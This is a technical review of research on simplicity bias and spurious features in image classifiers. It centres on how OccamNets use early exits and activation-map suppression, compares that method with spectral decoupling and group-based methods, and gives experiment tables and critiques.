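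Examples that contradict the spurious feature can end the starvation of the core feature. Suppose that in the logistic model the spurious feature has the wrong sign in 5% of the examples. The errors on these exceptions grow as w₁ grows, and only the core feature can reduce them without increasing the errors on the other 95%. The spurious feature's contribution to the score eventually settles at about 1.5 while w₂ keeps growing, so the model eventually classifies the exceptions correctly. However, a large network, unlike this two-weight model, can memorize the exceptions one by one, and their gradients then disappear as well.

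Pezeshki and colleagues propose spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖ŷ‖² on the size of the network's outputs ŷ. This penalizes very confident predictions, so a single feature can no longer drive the error to zero. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Random errors in the labels limited the best possible accuracy to 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. In a second task, recognizing blond hair in photographs of faces, gender was the spurious feature. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. However, the settings for the digit task were tuned on the test conditions, and the penalty for the face task had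 four settings to tune, so these figures are a better guide to what is possible than to what a user without such information could expect.

The network with the penalty still learned the colour. On images that contained colour and no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. It did better on full images because it had also learned the shape and was less certain about the colour. Spectral decoupling thus works by getting the network to use more features, which is the opposite of what a stronger preference for simplicity would do. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature still predicts the label at test time, because a network that never learns the weaker features has less opportunity to overfit.

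### Large features and simple features

In the logistic example, the two features are equally simple, since one threshold is enough for either. The model relies more on the spurious one because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues treat size as one source of availability, and they built datasets in which they could vary size separately from predictivity. Each example starts from two numbers, one for the spurious feature and one for the core feature. They multiply each number by an amplification factor and embed both in a 100-dimensional input. The core feature always predicts 90% of the labels.

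Using both features can be the right choice, so Hermann and colleagues compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier. For both, they measure how much more closely the decisions follow the spurious feature than the core feature, then subtract the optimal classifier's score from the network's. A positive result, which they call shortcut bias, means the network uses the spurious feature more than that feature's predictivity justifies.

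When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. In one series, where the spurious feature was 64 times as amplified as the core feature and predicted 85% of the labels, the shortcut bias increased with the number of layers. Linear models had little shortcut bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. Applying extra non-linear transformations to the core feature, which made it harder to recover, also increased the bias.

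The finding about linear models seems to conflict with the logistic example, in which a linear model strongly favors the larger feature. The difference is probably due to the data. Hermann and colleagues used features that are sometimes wrong, so a model that cannot memorize the exceptions always makes some errors, and these errors continue to correct its weights. In the logistic example, both features are perfectly predictive, so the errors vanish before the core weight has grown.

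The effect of depth gives some support to predicting from fewer layers, as OccamNet does. But the experiments used fully connected networks on artificial data. The bias was also already present with one hidden layer, so reducing depth would weaken it without removing it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how amplification and predictivity trade off in a very wide two-layer ReLU network. If a is a feature's amplification and μ a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. For example, it is more sensitive to a spurious feature with a = 2 and μ = 1, which is right 84% of the time, than to a core feature with a = 1 and μ = 1.5, which is right 93% of the time, because the products are 2 and 1.5. If the core feature instead has μ = 2.5, which makes it right 99% of the time, the network is more sensitive to the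 core feature. For linear networks, the theory gives no preference based on amplification. The derivation uses an approximate formula for the ReLU network and assumes little variation within each class. It gives the direction of the preference but not a practical estimate of its size.

The same pattern appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted 99% of the labels, and varied how well the background predicted them. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on images with a conflicting background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on those images improved when the bird was made larger, or when patches or colour were removed from the background. The network's preference for backgrounds therefore comes partly from their size and colour, which a simplicity measure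 that counts only the pieces of a decision boundary would not capture.

### How extreme the bias is

Shah and colleagues call simplicity bias extreme, but their evidence comes from artificial data. In the collages, the digit alone is enough to predict the label, so a network that has learned to use the digit has no errors left to learn from.

Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, changed the collages so that the digit only narrowed the answer to two of four classes. In the training images, one digit appeared only with cars and cats, and another only with trucks and dogs, so a network had to use the photograph to choose between the two. In a test with every combination of digit and photograph, the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time, close to the 98.3% of a network trained on photographs alone. But it identified the exact class only 49.2%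 of the time, compared with 87.8% for the photograph-only network. When a dog appeared with the digit that had always accompanied cars and cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time.

These networks used the complex feature only to the extent that the simple one left the label undecided. They did not learn the finer difference between a cat and a dog well, because the digit had always determined which of the two it was. Du then retrained only the last layer on images in which digit and photograph were independent. Accuracy rose to 68.1%, still almost 20 points below the network trained on photographs, so the earlier layers probably lacked much of the needed information too, or at least did not represent it in a form the last layer could use.

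Another way to question the claim is to look inside the network, which may hold information that its output doesn't use. The randomization test measures only the output. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained an 18-layer network on collages with ten classes, in which each digit always came with the same kind of photograph. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict the photograph's content from the last layer's activations, using collages in which the digit no longer predicted it. Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with 10% for chance and about 90% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The network had therefore kept some information about the photographs, though much less than it could have.

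Longer training made this information harder to extract. With a mild penalty on large weights, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 points between the 64th and 256th passes through the data. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. The features that described the photographs were still present but had become very weak compared with those for the digits.

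In a doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a four-layer fully connected network on the original two-class collages and examined its weight matrices with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. In the first layer of the ordinarily trained network, the top two directions detected the digits and carried little signal from the photographs. These two directions fit Shah and colleagues' account.

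Yunis then trained a series of new networks on the same images, barring each one from using the three leading directions in every layer of all the earlier networks. In the early rounds, swapping the digits between the two classes produced an error rate of almost 100%, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced an error rate of more than 70%. The networks used the photographs only once the method had removed the directions they used to read the digits. They also made more errors on ordinary test images, since the photographs are harder to classify.

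A classifier fitted to the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% in late ones, where chance is 50%. The middle layers therefore carried some information about the photographs even in networks whose output ignored them. Yunis cautions that both figures are probably too high, because the fitted classifier was almost as large as the network itself. Random initial weights would also pass on some of this information without any learning. In larger image networks, the method gave little improvement over ordinary ensembles.

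## How OccamNets limit depth and image area

The networks that Shah and colleagues trained relied on the simplest feature even when other features were more reliable. OccamNet nevertheless strengthens the preference for simplicity, favouring predictions that use few layers and few image locations. To limit depth, Shrestha and colleagues add early exits, which are classifiers attached partway through the network, so that an example can skip the remaining layers. They also add a loss term that limits the image area used for each prediction. Training requires no labels for the spurious features.

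### Early exits as a way to save computation

Researchers first put classifiers in the middle of a network to make training easier. The original Inception network for images had two, roughly one third and two thirds of the way through (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?*, 2020). Each contributed to the loss with a weight of 0.3, which gave the early layers a more direct gradient, and users could discard both after training.

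*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) kept such classifiers and used them to save time. At each exit, the network computes the entropy of the class probabilities, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. If the entropy is below a threshold, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. With one early exit, a small network for handwritten digits classified 94% of the test images at that exit and ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor, with no loss of accuracy. A 110-layer network for small photographs classified 41.5% of them at its first exit and ran 1.9 times as fast, but accuracy fell from 80.7% to 79.2%.

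Early exits may improve accuracy as well as speed. Scardapane and colleagues describe "over-thinking", in which a deeper network gets a prediction wrong that a shallower one would get right. Later designs replaced the entropy threshold with other rules, such as stopping when several exits agree or when a small trained component gives a high enough score. OccamNet uses such a component, which Shrestha and colleagues call an exit decision gate. They write that nobody had previously studied how early exits affect reliance on spurious features.

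### From image to prediction

The main version, OccamResNet-18, starts from ResNet-18, an 18-layer network whose convolutional layers form four blocks, B₀ to B₃. Each block Bⱼ has an exit module Eⱼ with four parts:

- Two 3 × 3 convolutional layers, Fⱼ, process the block's output. They have a quarter as many channels as that output, but at least 32.
- A 1 × 1 convolutional layer, Cⱼ, converts the result into class activation maps. There is one map per class, and each is a grid of scores showing how strongly each image location supports that class.
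- The output predictor, Oⱼ, averages each map over all its locations. This gives one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
- The gate, Gⱼ, also takes its input from Fⱼ. It has a hidden layer of 16 ReLU units and a sigmoid output, which gives a score ĝⱼ between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the example can exit here.

The exit modules add parameters, so Shrestha and colleagues reduce the width of the first block from 64 channels to 48. Each later block has twice as many channels as the one before. With 1,000 classes, the resulting network has 8 million parameters, compared with 12 million for ResNet-18. A version with 58 channels in the first block has about as many parameters as ResNet-18.

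Suppose a trained OccamResNet-18 receives a 160 × 160 image of a seven from Biased MNIST, the dataset of digits with six spurious features. The gate scores in this example are invented.

1. B₀ turns the image into a 40 × 40 grid with 48 channels. Its exit, E₀, plays a part only in training, so the grid passes straight to the next block.
2. B₁ produces a 20 × 20 grid with 96 channels. E₁ computes ten class activation maps and averages them, and the highest score goes to "1". The gate score is 0.30, which is below 0.5, so the image continues.
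3. B₂ produces a 10 × 10 grid with 192 channels. The highest average at E₂ belongs to "7", and the gate score is 0.80. The network returns "7" and never runs B₃.

If the second gate score had also been below 0.5, the image would have gone on to E₃, which classifies everything that reaches it. The preference for low depth is therefore a choice between using two, three or all four blocks for a prediction. During training, every image passes through all the blocks. A full pass takes 2.11 billion multiply-and-add operations, compared with 1.82 billion for ResNet-18, so OccamNet saves computation only if enough images exit early.

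### Limiting the image area

The total loss has three parts:

L = L_O + λ_CS · L_CS + λ_G · L_G

L_O is the output loss, which rewards correct predictions at the exits. L_CS is the map-suppression loss, and L_G trains the gates. Shrestha and colleagues weight L_CS by λ_CS = 0.1 and L_G by λ_G = 1 throughout.

The map-suppression loss at an exit is

L_CS = Σₗ 1[cₗ(y) < c̄(y)] · KL(cₗ, u)

The sum runs over all locations l in the grid. At each location, a softmax over the class scores gives the class probabilities cₗ, where cₗ(y) is the probability of the true class y. The average of cₗ(y) over the grid is c̄(y). The factor with the square brackets is 1 if cₗ(y) is below c̄(y) and 0 otherwise. The uniform distribution u gives each of the n classes a probability of 1/n. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal.

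For example, in a problem with ten classes, the true class might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10 across a grid of four locations. The average is 0.40, so the loss applies to the last two locations, which are below it. The loss pushes them towards a probability of 0.10 for every class. Once both reach that point, they add the same score to every class, so the prediction depends only on the first two locations.

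This loss concentrates the evidence but doesn't determine where. If the background supports the true class more strongly than the bird does, the bird's locations fall below average and the loss suppresses them. The loss also doesn't limit the total area. A map that supports the true class equally at every location covers the whole image but incurs no penalty, because no location is below average. A uniform background texture could in principle produce such a map.

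A single location in the grid can also depend on a large area of the image. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring locations, so the area that can influence one location grows with depth. In a standard ResNet-18 with the two extra layers of an exit module, a single location at E₁ can depend on a patch about 130 pixels wide, most of the width of a Biased MNIST image. A map with one small bright region can therefore carry information from the area around that region.

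### Weighting the exits

The output loss adds up the errors of all four exits:

L_O = Σⱼ Wⱼ · CE(ŷⱼ, y)

CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction ŷⱼ of exit Eⱼ and the true label y. The weight Wⱼ varies by example, and its formula for the first exit differs from the one for the other exits.

Shrestha and colleagues train E₀ to exaggerate the bias in the data by weighting each example's loss by W₀ = p₀³, where p₀ is the probability that E₀ gives to the true class. An example with p₀ = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.729, and one with p₀ = 0.3 gets 0.027. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the harder example would count seven times as much, because its remaining error (1 − p₀) is 0.7 and the easier example's is 0.1. If the weights are treated as constants within each step, multiplying the errors by them gives 0.019 for the harder example and 0.073 for the easier one, which now counts almost four times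 as much. This reinforces whichever cue first gives correct answers, and in a biased dataset that cue is likely to be spurious.

E₀'s exaggerated bias would damage the rest of the network if it spread to the shared layers, so Shrestha and colleagues block E₀'s gradients before they reach B₀, which learns only from the later exits. They also leave E₀ out at test time. Other methods train a separate model to exaggerate bias, while OccamNets use a small branch of the main network.

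For the later exits, the weight depends on the gate before:

Wⱼ = 1 − ĝⱼ₋₁ + ε

with ε = 0.1. If the previous gate gives an example a score of 0.95, the next exit gives it a weight of 0.15. If the score is 0.10, the weight is 1.00. Deeper exits thus concentrate on examples that the previous exit probably misclassifies, and the constant ε ensures that no example's weight falls to zero. The weights for E₁, the first exit in use at test time, come from the gate on E₀. Examples that are easy for the biased exit therefore count for less at E₁.

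### Training the gates

Each gate learns to predict whether its exit is right. For every training example, the target g is 1 if the exit classifies the example correctly and 0 if it does not. (Shrestha and colleagues use the same letter for the target and for the score in the weight formula, but they describe the latter as the gate's prediction.) The loss for one gate is

L_G = Σₖ Σᵢ 1[gᵢ = k] · BCE(gᵢ, ĝᵢ) / √nₖ

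where k is 0 or 1, i runs over the examples and nₖ is the number of examples whose target is k. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log ĝ when the target is 1 and −log(1 − ĝ) when it is 0.

The denominator limits how much the larger group dominates the loss. Suppose an exit classifies 100 examples correctly and 25 incorrectly, with the same average BCE in both groups. Without the denominator, the correct group would contribute four times as much to the loss. Dividing by √100 = 10 and √25 = 5 reduces the ratio to two. Dividing by nₖ itself would make the contributions equal. When Shrestha and colleagues tried this on Biased MNIST, the share of test images that left at E₁ fell from 59.8% to 8.8%, and accuracy barely changed. They kept the square root because it favours early exits. The share of early exits therefore depends on the choice of denominator as well as the difficulty of the images.

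Large networks often classify their entire training set correctly. Every gate target would then be 1, so each gate would learn to let every example exit. The gate scores would approach 1, and the next exit's weight would fall to about 0.1 for all examples. To prevent this, the method stops updating an exit's gate targets once that exit's training accuracy, averaged over the classes, reaches a threshold. For Biased MNIST, the threshold is 50% at E₀ and rises by 10 points with each exit, to 80% at E₃. For a dataset of photographs of human actions, Shrestha and colleagues started at 10%, because higher values made more examples exit at E₁ and reduced accuracy. The starting threshold is the only setting they recommend tuning for each new dataset.

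The gates' targets are frozen fairly early in training, so each one reflects whether the exit was right at that point. Networks tend to learn simple features first. If the spurious feature is the simple one, most examples with a target of 1 will be bias-aligned, and the gate will partly learn to recognize bias-aligned examples.

Gradients from the gate loss stop at the gate and don't reach Fⱼ or any of the blocks. Shrestha and colleagues blocked them because they found in preliminary experiments that doing so made training more stable and improved accuracy. As a result, B₀ and B₁ learn from the output and suppression losses at E₁, E₂ and E₃, B₂ from those at E₂ and E₃, and B₃ from those at E₃ alone.

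### How other multi-exit networks learn

OccamNet trains its blocks and exits at the same time. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) call this joint training and describe it as the most common approach. They compared it with disjoint training, which trains the main network, freezes it and then trains the exits. They also tested their own mixed procedure, which trains the main network first and then everything together. The table shows the accuracy of a small vision transformer on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, when its average computation is limited to a given share of the full network's.

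| Training | 25% of computation | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 10.2% | 35.2% | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Joint | 36.4% | 61.9% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Mixed | 35.9% | 63.0% | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Disjoint training does badly at the early exits because the frozen layers never learn features that suit those exits. Joint training improves the early exits but makes the last one somewhat worse, and the mixed procedure avoids most of that decline.

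Recent work uses all of these approaches and others. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) freezes the main network. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks* (Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho, 2026) trains the main network first, then adds exits one at a time, with a penalty that protects existing exits. In a test with a 34-layer network and small photographs in 100 classes, one version reached 70.5% accuracy with a quarter of the computation, while joint training reached 62.8%. With the full computation, their accuracy was almost equal.

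*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) weights each exit in proportion to its depth, using the same weights for every example, so the twelfth exit counts twelve times as much as the first. The scheme closest to OccamNet's is in *Confidence-Gated Training for Efficient Early-Exit Neural Networks*, by Mokssit, Karrakchou and colleagues (2025). In its strict form, a deeper exit is trained on an example only if every earlier exit was wrong or had low confidence. This left the last of three exits with too few examples, and its training loss stalled at about 0.80. A softer form, which reduces the weight gradually, brought the loss down to between 0.60 and 0.62. OccamNet's ε guards against the same problem, although a weight of 0.1 is still small. Only OccamNet uses such weights to reduce reliance on spurious features. Mokssit and colleagues designed theirs to save computation, and the other three studies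 also judge their methods by accuracy and computation.

### Does the simplest rule use shape?

Shrestha and colleagues expect a preference for simplicity to lead the network to the digit's shape, but a rule based on colour alone uses just as few cues. OccamNet limits depth and image area, and neither measure clearly favours shape. A single pixel of the digit reveals its colour, while its shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels, so colour should be available at a lower depth. Colour and shape also occupy the same image locations, so the suppression loss cannot separate them. The loss is more likely to reduce reliance on the background texture and the extra letters in Biased MNIST, which lie outside the digit, but only if the digit's locations already support the true class more strongly than other locations do.

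Theory supports the worry that the first simple rule a network learns may rely on a spurious feature. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) analyses a two-layer network early in training. If the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its strength than the core feature, the network's output for bias-aligned examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, even though the core feature predicts the class better.

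OccamNet's first exit, E₀, shows that a single block is deep enough for a rule based on the background. On COCO-on-Places, a dataset of objects pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the label, E₀ classified 67.2% of test images correctly when the backgrounds matched the labels as in training. When they did not, its accuracy fell to 11.2%, which is chance for nine classes. Shrestha and colleagues trained this exit to exaggerate bias, so other shallow exits might not fail this way.

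Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined how different depths contribute to shortcut learning in ordinary networks. They trained some blocks of a network on biased images and the rest on unbiased ones, then measured how much of the extra error from biased training remained. Early blocks "encode" the spurious feature to the extent that training only them on unbiased images removes the extra error. They "forget" the core feature to the extent that the error remains when only the later blocks are trained on unbiased images. The table adds up the results, as shares of the extra error, for a pretrained ResNet-18 through its second residual block, where OccamNet has its first usable exit.

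| Dataset and spurious feature | Encoding up to the second block | Forgetting up to the second block | Forgetting added by the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, watermark | 39% | 3% | 76% |
| Waterbirds, background | 37% | 2% | 67% |
| CelebA (faces), gender | 7% | 1% | 80% |

At this depth the network retains almost everything it needs to use the core feature, which favours early exits. However, on two of the three datasets it has already completed more than a third of its encoding of the spurious feature. The final classification layer accounts for most of the forgetting, and each OccamNet exit has its own classification layer. Predicting from an earlier block therefore keeps the step that contributes most to forgetting.

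If neither measure of simplicity reliably favours the core feature, the exit weights might do so. Suppose 95% of the training examples are bias-aligned, and the gate on E₀ scores them 0.95 and the bias-conflicting ones 0.10. Per 100 examples, the total weight at E₁ is 95 × 0.15 = 14.25 for the bias-aligned group and 5 × 1.00 = 5 for the bias-conflicting group, which therefore has 26% of the weight instead of 5%. With a perfect gate, the weights would be 0.1 and 1.1, and the share would rise to 37%. This should make the spurious feature less useful to E₁, but it works by giving more weight to bias-conflicting examples, as many other methods do, and not by making the network prefer a simpler function. This reweighting also cannot explain most of OccamNet's advantage over ordinary training, because setting all the weights to 1 lowered accuracy by less than three points on COCO-on-Places and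 slightly raised it on Biased MNIST.

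## What the OccamNet experiments showed

Shrestha and colleagues compared OccamResNet-18 with an ordinary ResNet-18 on three image datasets with spurious features. OccamResNet-18 was far more accurate on one dataset, moderately more accurate on another and about equal on the third. They also removed its components one at a time, and the results suggest that early exits contribute little to the gain.

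### The three datasets

Biased MNIST has 50,000 training images, and the task is to identify the handwritten digit in each. The digit appears in one cell of a 5 × 5 grid. Each image also has six spurious factors: the digit's size and colour, the type and colour of the background texture, and the letters in other cells and their colour. In the training set, each factor takes the value associated with the digit 95% of the time. For example, if red is the colour associated with ones, 95% of the ones are red. In the test set, each factor takes that value only 10% of the time, so it no longer helps to identify the digit.

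If the factors vary independently, all six match the digit in about 73% of the training images (0.95⁶). The chance that none of them matches is 0.05⁶, or one in 64 million, so the training set almost certainly contains no such image. In the test set, none of the factors matches the digit in 53% of the images (0.9⁶).

COCO-on-Places has 7,200 training images in nine classes. Each shows an object pasted onto a scene that usually goes with it, such as a bird in front of trees. There are three test sets: one with the same pairings as in training, one with backgrounds that never occur in training, and one with familiar backgrounds that no longer match the object. The main results are for the last set, which is the hardest.

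Nam and colleagues built BAR (Biased Action Recognition) from photographs of six actions. All 1,941 training images show the action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. The 654 test images show it elsewhere, such as climbing on a snowy slope. Because BAR is small, Shrestha and colleagues first trained both networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. Without this pretraining, both scored 15 to 20 points lower.

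### Accuracy against ordinary networks and other methods

Shrestha and colleagues also tested four methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features, using both ResNet-18 and OccamResNet-18. Spectral decoupling penalizes very confident predictions. Group upweighting gives more weight to examples from small groups, and group DRO concentrates on whichever group has the largest loss. Predictive group invariance (PGI) penalizes differences between the predictions for easy and hard groups of the same class. Group upweighting, group DRO and PGI require a group label for each training image, unlike spectral decoupling and OccamNet.

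The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, with ResNet-18 before the arrow and OccamResNet-18 after it.

| Method | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (for OccamNet, its own losses) | 36.8 → 65.0 | 35.6 → 43.4 | 51.3 → 52.6 |
| Spectral decoupling | 37.1 → 55.2 | 35.4 → 39.4 | 51.3 → 52.3 |
| Group upweighting | 37.7 → 65.7 | 35.2 → 42.9 | 51.1 → 52.2 |
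| Group DRO | 19.2 → 29.8 | 35.3 → 40.7 | 38.7 → 52.9 |
| PGI | 48.6 → 69.6 | 42.7 → 43.6 | 53.6 → 55.9 |

On Biased MNIST, OccamNet beats the best rival, PGI on an ordinary ResNet, by 16.4 points. On COCO-on-Places the two score about the same, although PGI had group labels. On BAR, OccamNet beats ordinary training by 1.3 points, but the standard deviation between runs is 1.9 points for both networks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

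Every method did better on OccamResNet than on ResNet, but adding a method to OccamNet did not always help. Spectral decoupling lowered OccamNet's accuracy from 65.0% to 55.2% on Biased MNIST and from 43.4% to 39.4% on COCO-on-Places. This may be because spectral decoupling pushes a network to use more features, while OccamNet is meant to use fewer. Only PGI raised OccamNet's average accuracy on all three datasets, and its gain on COCO-on-Places was just 0.2 points.

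The gain does not come from OccamNet's smaller size. A wider version with as many parameters as ResNet-18 scored slightly higher, at 65.9%, 43.8% and 53.5%. The design also helped two other image networks:

| Network | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 34.4 → 59.2 | 34.2 → 39.2 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 40.4 → 49.9 | 34.9 → 40.1 |

OccamNet lost little accuracy where the spurious feature remained useful. On COCO-on-Places with the usual backgrounds, it scored 84.0%, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training and 77.5% for PGI. On unseen backgrounds, it scored 55.8%, compared with 53.2% for ordinary training and 52.8% for PGI. On 100 classes of ImageNet, its top five predictions included the correct class for 92.1% of images, compared with 92.6% for ResNet-18, and it classified about 61% of the images before its last exit. This shows that the design does little harm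 on less biased photographs. Shrestha and colleagues did not test the ImageNet networks on images with altered spurious features, so the experiment did not measure robustness at that scale.

OccamNet's advantage depends on how strong the spurious correlations are. When each factor in Biased MNIST matched the digit in only 75% of the training images, all the methods had similar accuracy. When the figure was 95%, OccamNet outperformed both ordinary training and PGI even when it used a quarter of the training images and they used all of them. When trained on 1% of the images, every method was close to chance.

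### Which component causes the gain

In a series of ablations, Shrestha and colleagues removed the extra exits, the map suppression and the exit weights one at a time.

| Variant | Exits | Map suppression | Exit weights | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | One | No | No | 36.8% | 35.6% |
| One exit, at the end | One | Not stated | No | 35.9% | 35.0% |
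| No map suppression | Four | No | Yes | 48.2% | 37.1% |
| Equal exit weights | Four | Yes | No | 66.3% | 40.8% |
| Full OccamResNet-18 | Four | Yes | Yes | 65.0% | 43.4% |

The equal-weights row confirms that reweighting explains little, even though equal weights also stop E₀ from exaggerating the bias. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that equal weights raised accuracy on Biased MNIST because the earlier exits can handle most of its images, so reweighting leaves the later exits with too little training. On COCO-on-Places, reweighting accounts for 2.6 points of OccamNet's 7.8-point gain over ResNet-18.

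The method of Nam and colleagues also uses a deliberately biased classifier to find hard examples, but it depends on reweighting, whereas OccamNet mostly does not. When they replaced the bias-exaggerating loss with an ordinary one, accuracy on coloured digits fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with ordinary training.

Map suppression accounts for most of OccamNet's advantage on both datasets. Removing it loses 16.8 of the 28.2 points on Biased MNIST and 6.3 of the 7.8 points on COCO-on-Places. Without suppression, the exits and exit weights still add 11.4 points on Biased MNIST, but only 1.5 on COCO-on-Places.

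The single-exit result is harder to interpret because Shrestha and colleagues do not state whether that network kept the suppression loss. If it did, suppression at the last exit alone has no benefit, and the large gain requires both suppression and earlier exits. If it did not, the variant is little more than a ResNet with a few extra layers, so its low score is unsurprising. In that case, suppression alone might still produce most of the gain on an ordinary network.

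Stopping early at test time does not explain the gain either. Shrestha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each exit when every test image used it:

| Dataset | All at E₁ | All at E₂ | All at E₃ | Exit chosen by the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 65.1% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| COCO-on-Places | 42.4% | 43.4% | 41.4% | 43.4% |
| BAR | 47.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 52.6% |

On Biased MNIST, the full-depth exit E₃ scores 65.5%, while a network whose only exit is at the same depth scores 35.9%. Both use all four blocks to predict, so the difference must come from training. The extra exits force the earlier blocks to learn features that can identify the digit, and the later blocks build on those features. This also explains why accuracy hardly changed when a different gate loss let far fewer images exit at E₁.

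The gates do not reliably select the images that an early exit classifies correctly. On COCO-on-Places, 36.5% of the test images exited at E₁, and E₁ classified only 31.3% of them correctly. Its accuracy on all the test images was 42.4%, which implies that it was right on about 49% of the images that did not exit there.

A single run on the three COCO-on-Places test sets suggests why. With the usual backgrounds, 54.6% of the images exited at E₁, and 94.7% of these were classified correctly. With unseen backgrounds, only 13.1% exited there, although E₁ would have classified 51.7% of all the images correctly. Familiar backgrounds apparently made the gate more likely to let images exit early, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognize bias-aligned examples.

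### Simplicity or localisation

The next table divides the Biased MNIST test images by whether one factor has the value that was associated with the digit in training. A large gap between the two groups means that accuracy still depends on that factor.

| Factor | ResNet-18: match / no match | Gap | OccamResNet-18: match / no match | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 87.2% / 31.3% | 55.9 | 94.6% / 61.7% | 32.9 |
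| Digit colour | 78.5% / 32.1% | 46.4 | 96.3% / 61.5% | 34.8 |
| Texture type | 76.1% / 32.4% | 43.7 | 81.6% / 63.1% | 18.5 |
| Texture colour | 41.9% / 36.3% | 5.6 | 66.8% / 64.8% | 2.0 |
| Letters | 46.7% / 35.7% | 11.0 | 64.7% / 65.1% | −0.4 |
| Letter colour | 45.7% / 35.9% | 9.8 | 64.7% / 65.1% | −0.4 |

OccamNet makes almost no use of the letters, which occupy other cells of the grid, but it relies heavily on the digit's size and colour. It misclassifies 3.7% of digits that have their usual colour and 38.5% of those that do not. With PGI added, the gap in error rates is still 30.5 points for colour and 28.7 for size. Reliance on the texture type falls between that on the letters and that on size and colour, perhaps because the texture covers the area around the digit as well as the rest of the image.

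Of three possible explanations, localisation fits the results in the table best. Localisation means that the network draws its evidence from a smaller part of the image, which should mainly remove cues that lie away from the digit. If OccamNet instead preferred rules with fewer cues, it should drop the digit's colour as readily as the letters, because both are extra cues. Reweighting gives more weight to exceptions of every kind, so it should reduce all the gaps.

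Localisation does not directly explain why the gaps for size and colour also shrank. Accuracy on digits with an unusual colour rose from 32.1% to 61.5%, so OccamNet must use the shape more effectively. This could be an indirect effect of localisation, since a network that no longer confuses the letters with the digit makes fewer mistakes whatever colour the digit has.

Localisation may also explain why suppression works well with early exits. The class activation map at E₁ has 16 locations for each cell of the Biased MNIST grid, while the map at E₃ has only one. Suppression at E₁ can therefore select a much smaller region. No ablation tests this directly, but one could apply the suppression loss to each exit separately, or add it to an ordinary ResNet.

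Shrestha and colleagues also compare heat maps from OccamNet and ordinary networks. OccamNet's maps highlight smaller regions that include the target object. However, they are the network's own class activation maps, while the maps for the ordinary networks come from Grad-CAM, which estimates such maps from gradients. Some of the difference could therefore come from the mapping method.

The heat maps and exit percentages do not measure the complexity of the learned function. Shrestha and colleagues did not count the pieces of its decision boundary, measure its frequencies or estimate its description length. Using fewer image locations is simpler by one definition, but the experiments do not show that OccamNet's functions are simpler by any of the others.

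### Weaknesses in the comparisons

All three datasets are small, and two are artificial. The rival methods also performed unusually badly on Biased MNIST. Group DRO scored 19.2% even though it had the group labels, while ordinary training scored 36.8%.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute this to the large number of groups. They put images in the same group only if the digit and all six factors were identical. If the factors were independent, this would divide the 50,000 images into roughly 2,000 groups, most containing a single image. A method that concentrates on the worst group would often focus on one image at a time. Lower learning rates and stronger penalties on large weights did not solve the problem. With groups this small, the experiment provides little evidence about how group DRO performs with a few well-populated groups.

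The OccamNet team had introduced an easier form of Biased MNIST, with a 3 × 3 grid and factors that matched the digit 70% of the time. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) had already shown that group DRO and group upweighting did worse on it than ordinary training, scoring 27.2% and 30.1% against 42.0%. Of the seven methods tested, Nam and colleagues' scored highest, at 56.6%. It needs no group labels, so it is a natural comparison for OccamNet, but the OccamNet experiments did not include it.

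Results on BAR are hard to compare across studies. Nam and colleagues reported 63.0% for their method and 51.9% for ordinary training, a much larger improvement than OccamNet's. However, Teney and colleagues nearly matched this result with a well-tuned ordinary classifier on features from a ResNet-50. They also note that more complex models happen to do better on BAR, which would limit how much a preference for simplicity could help.

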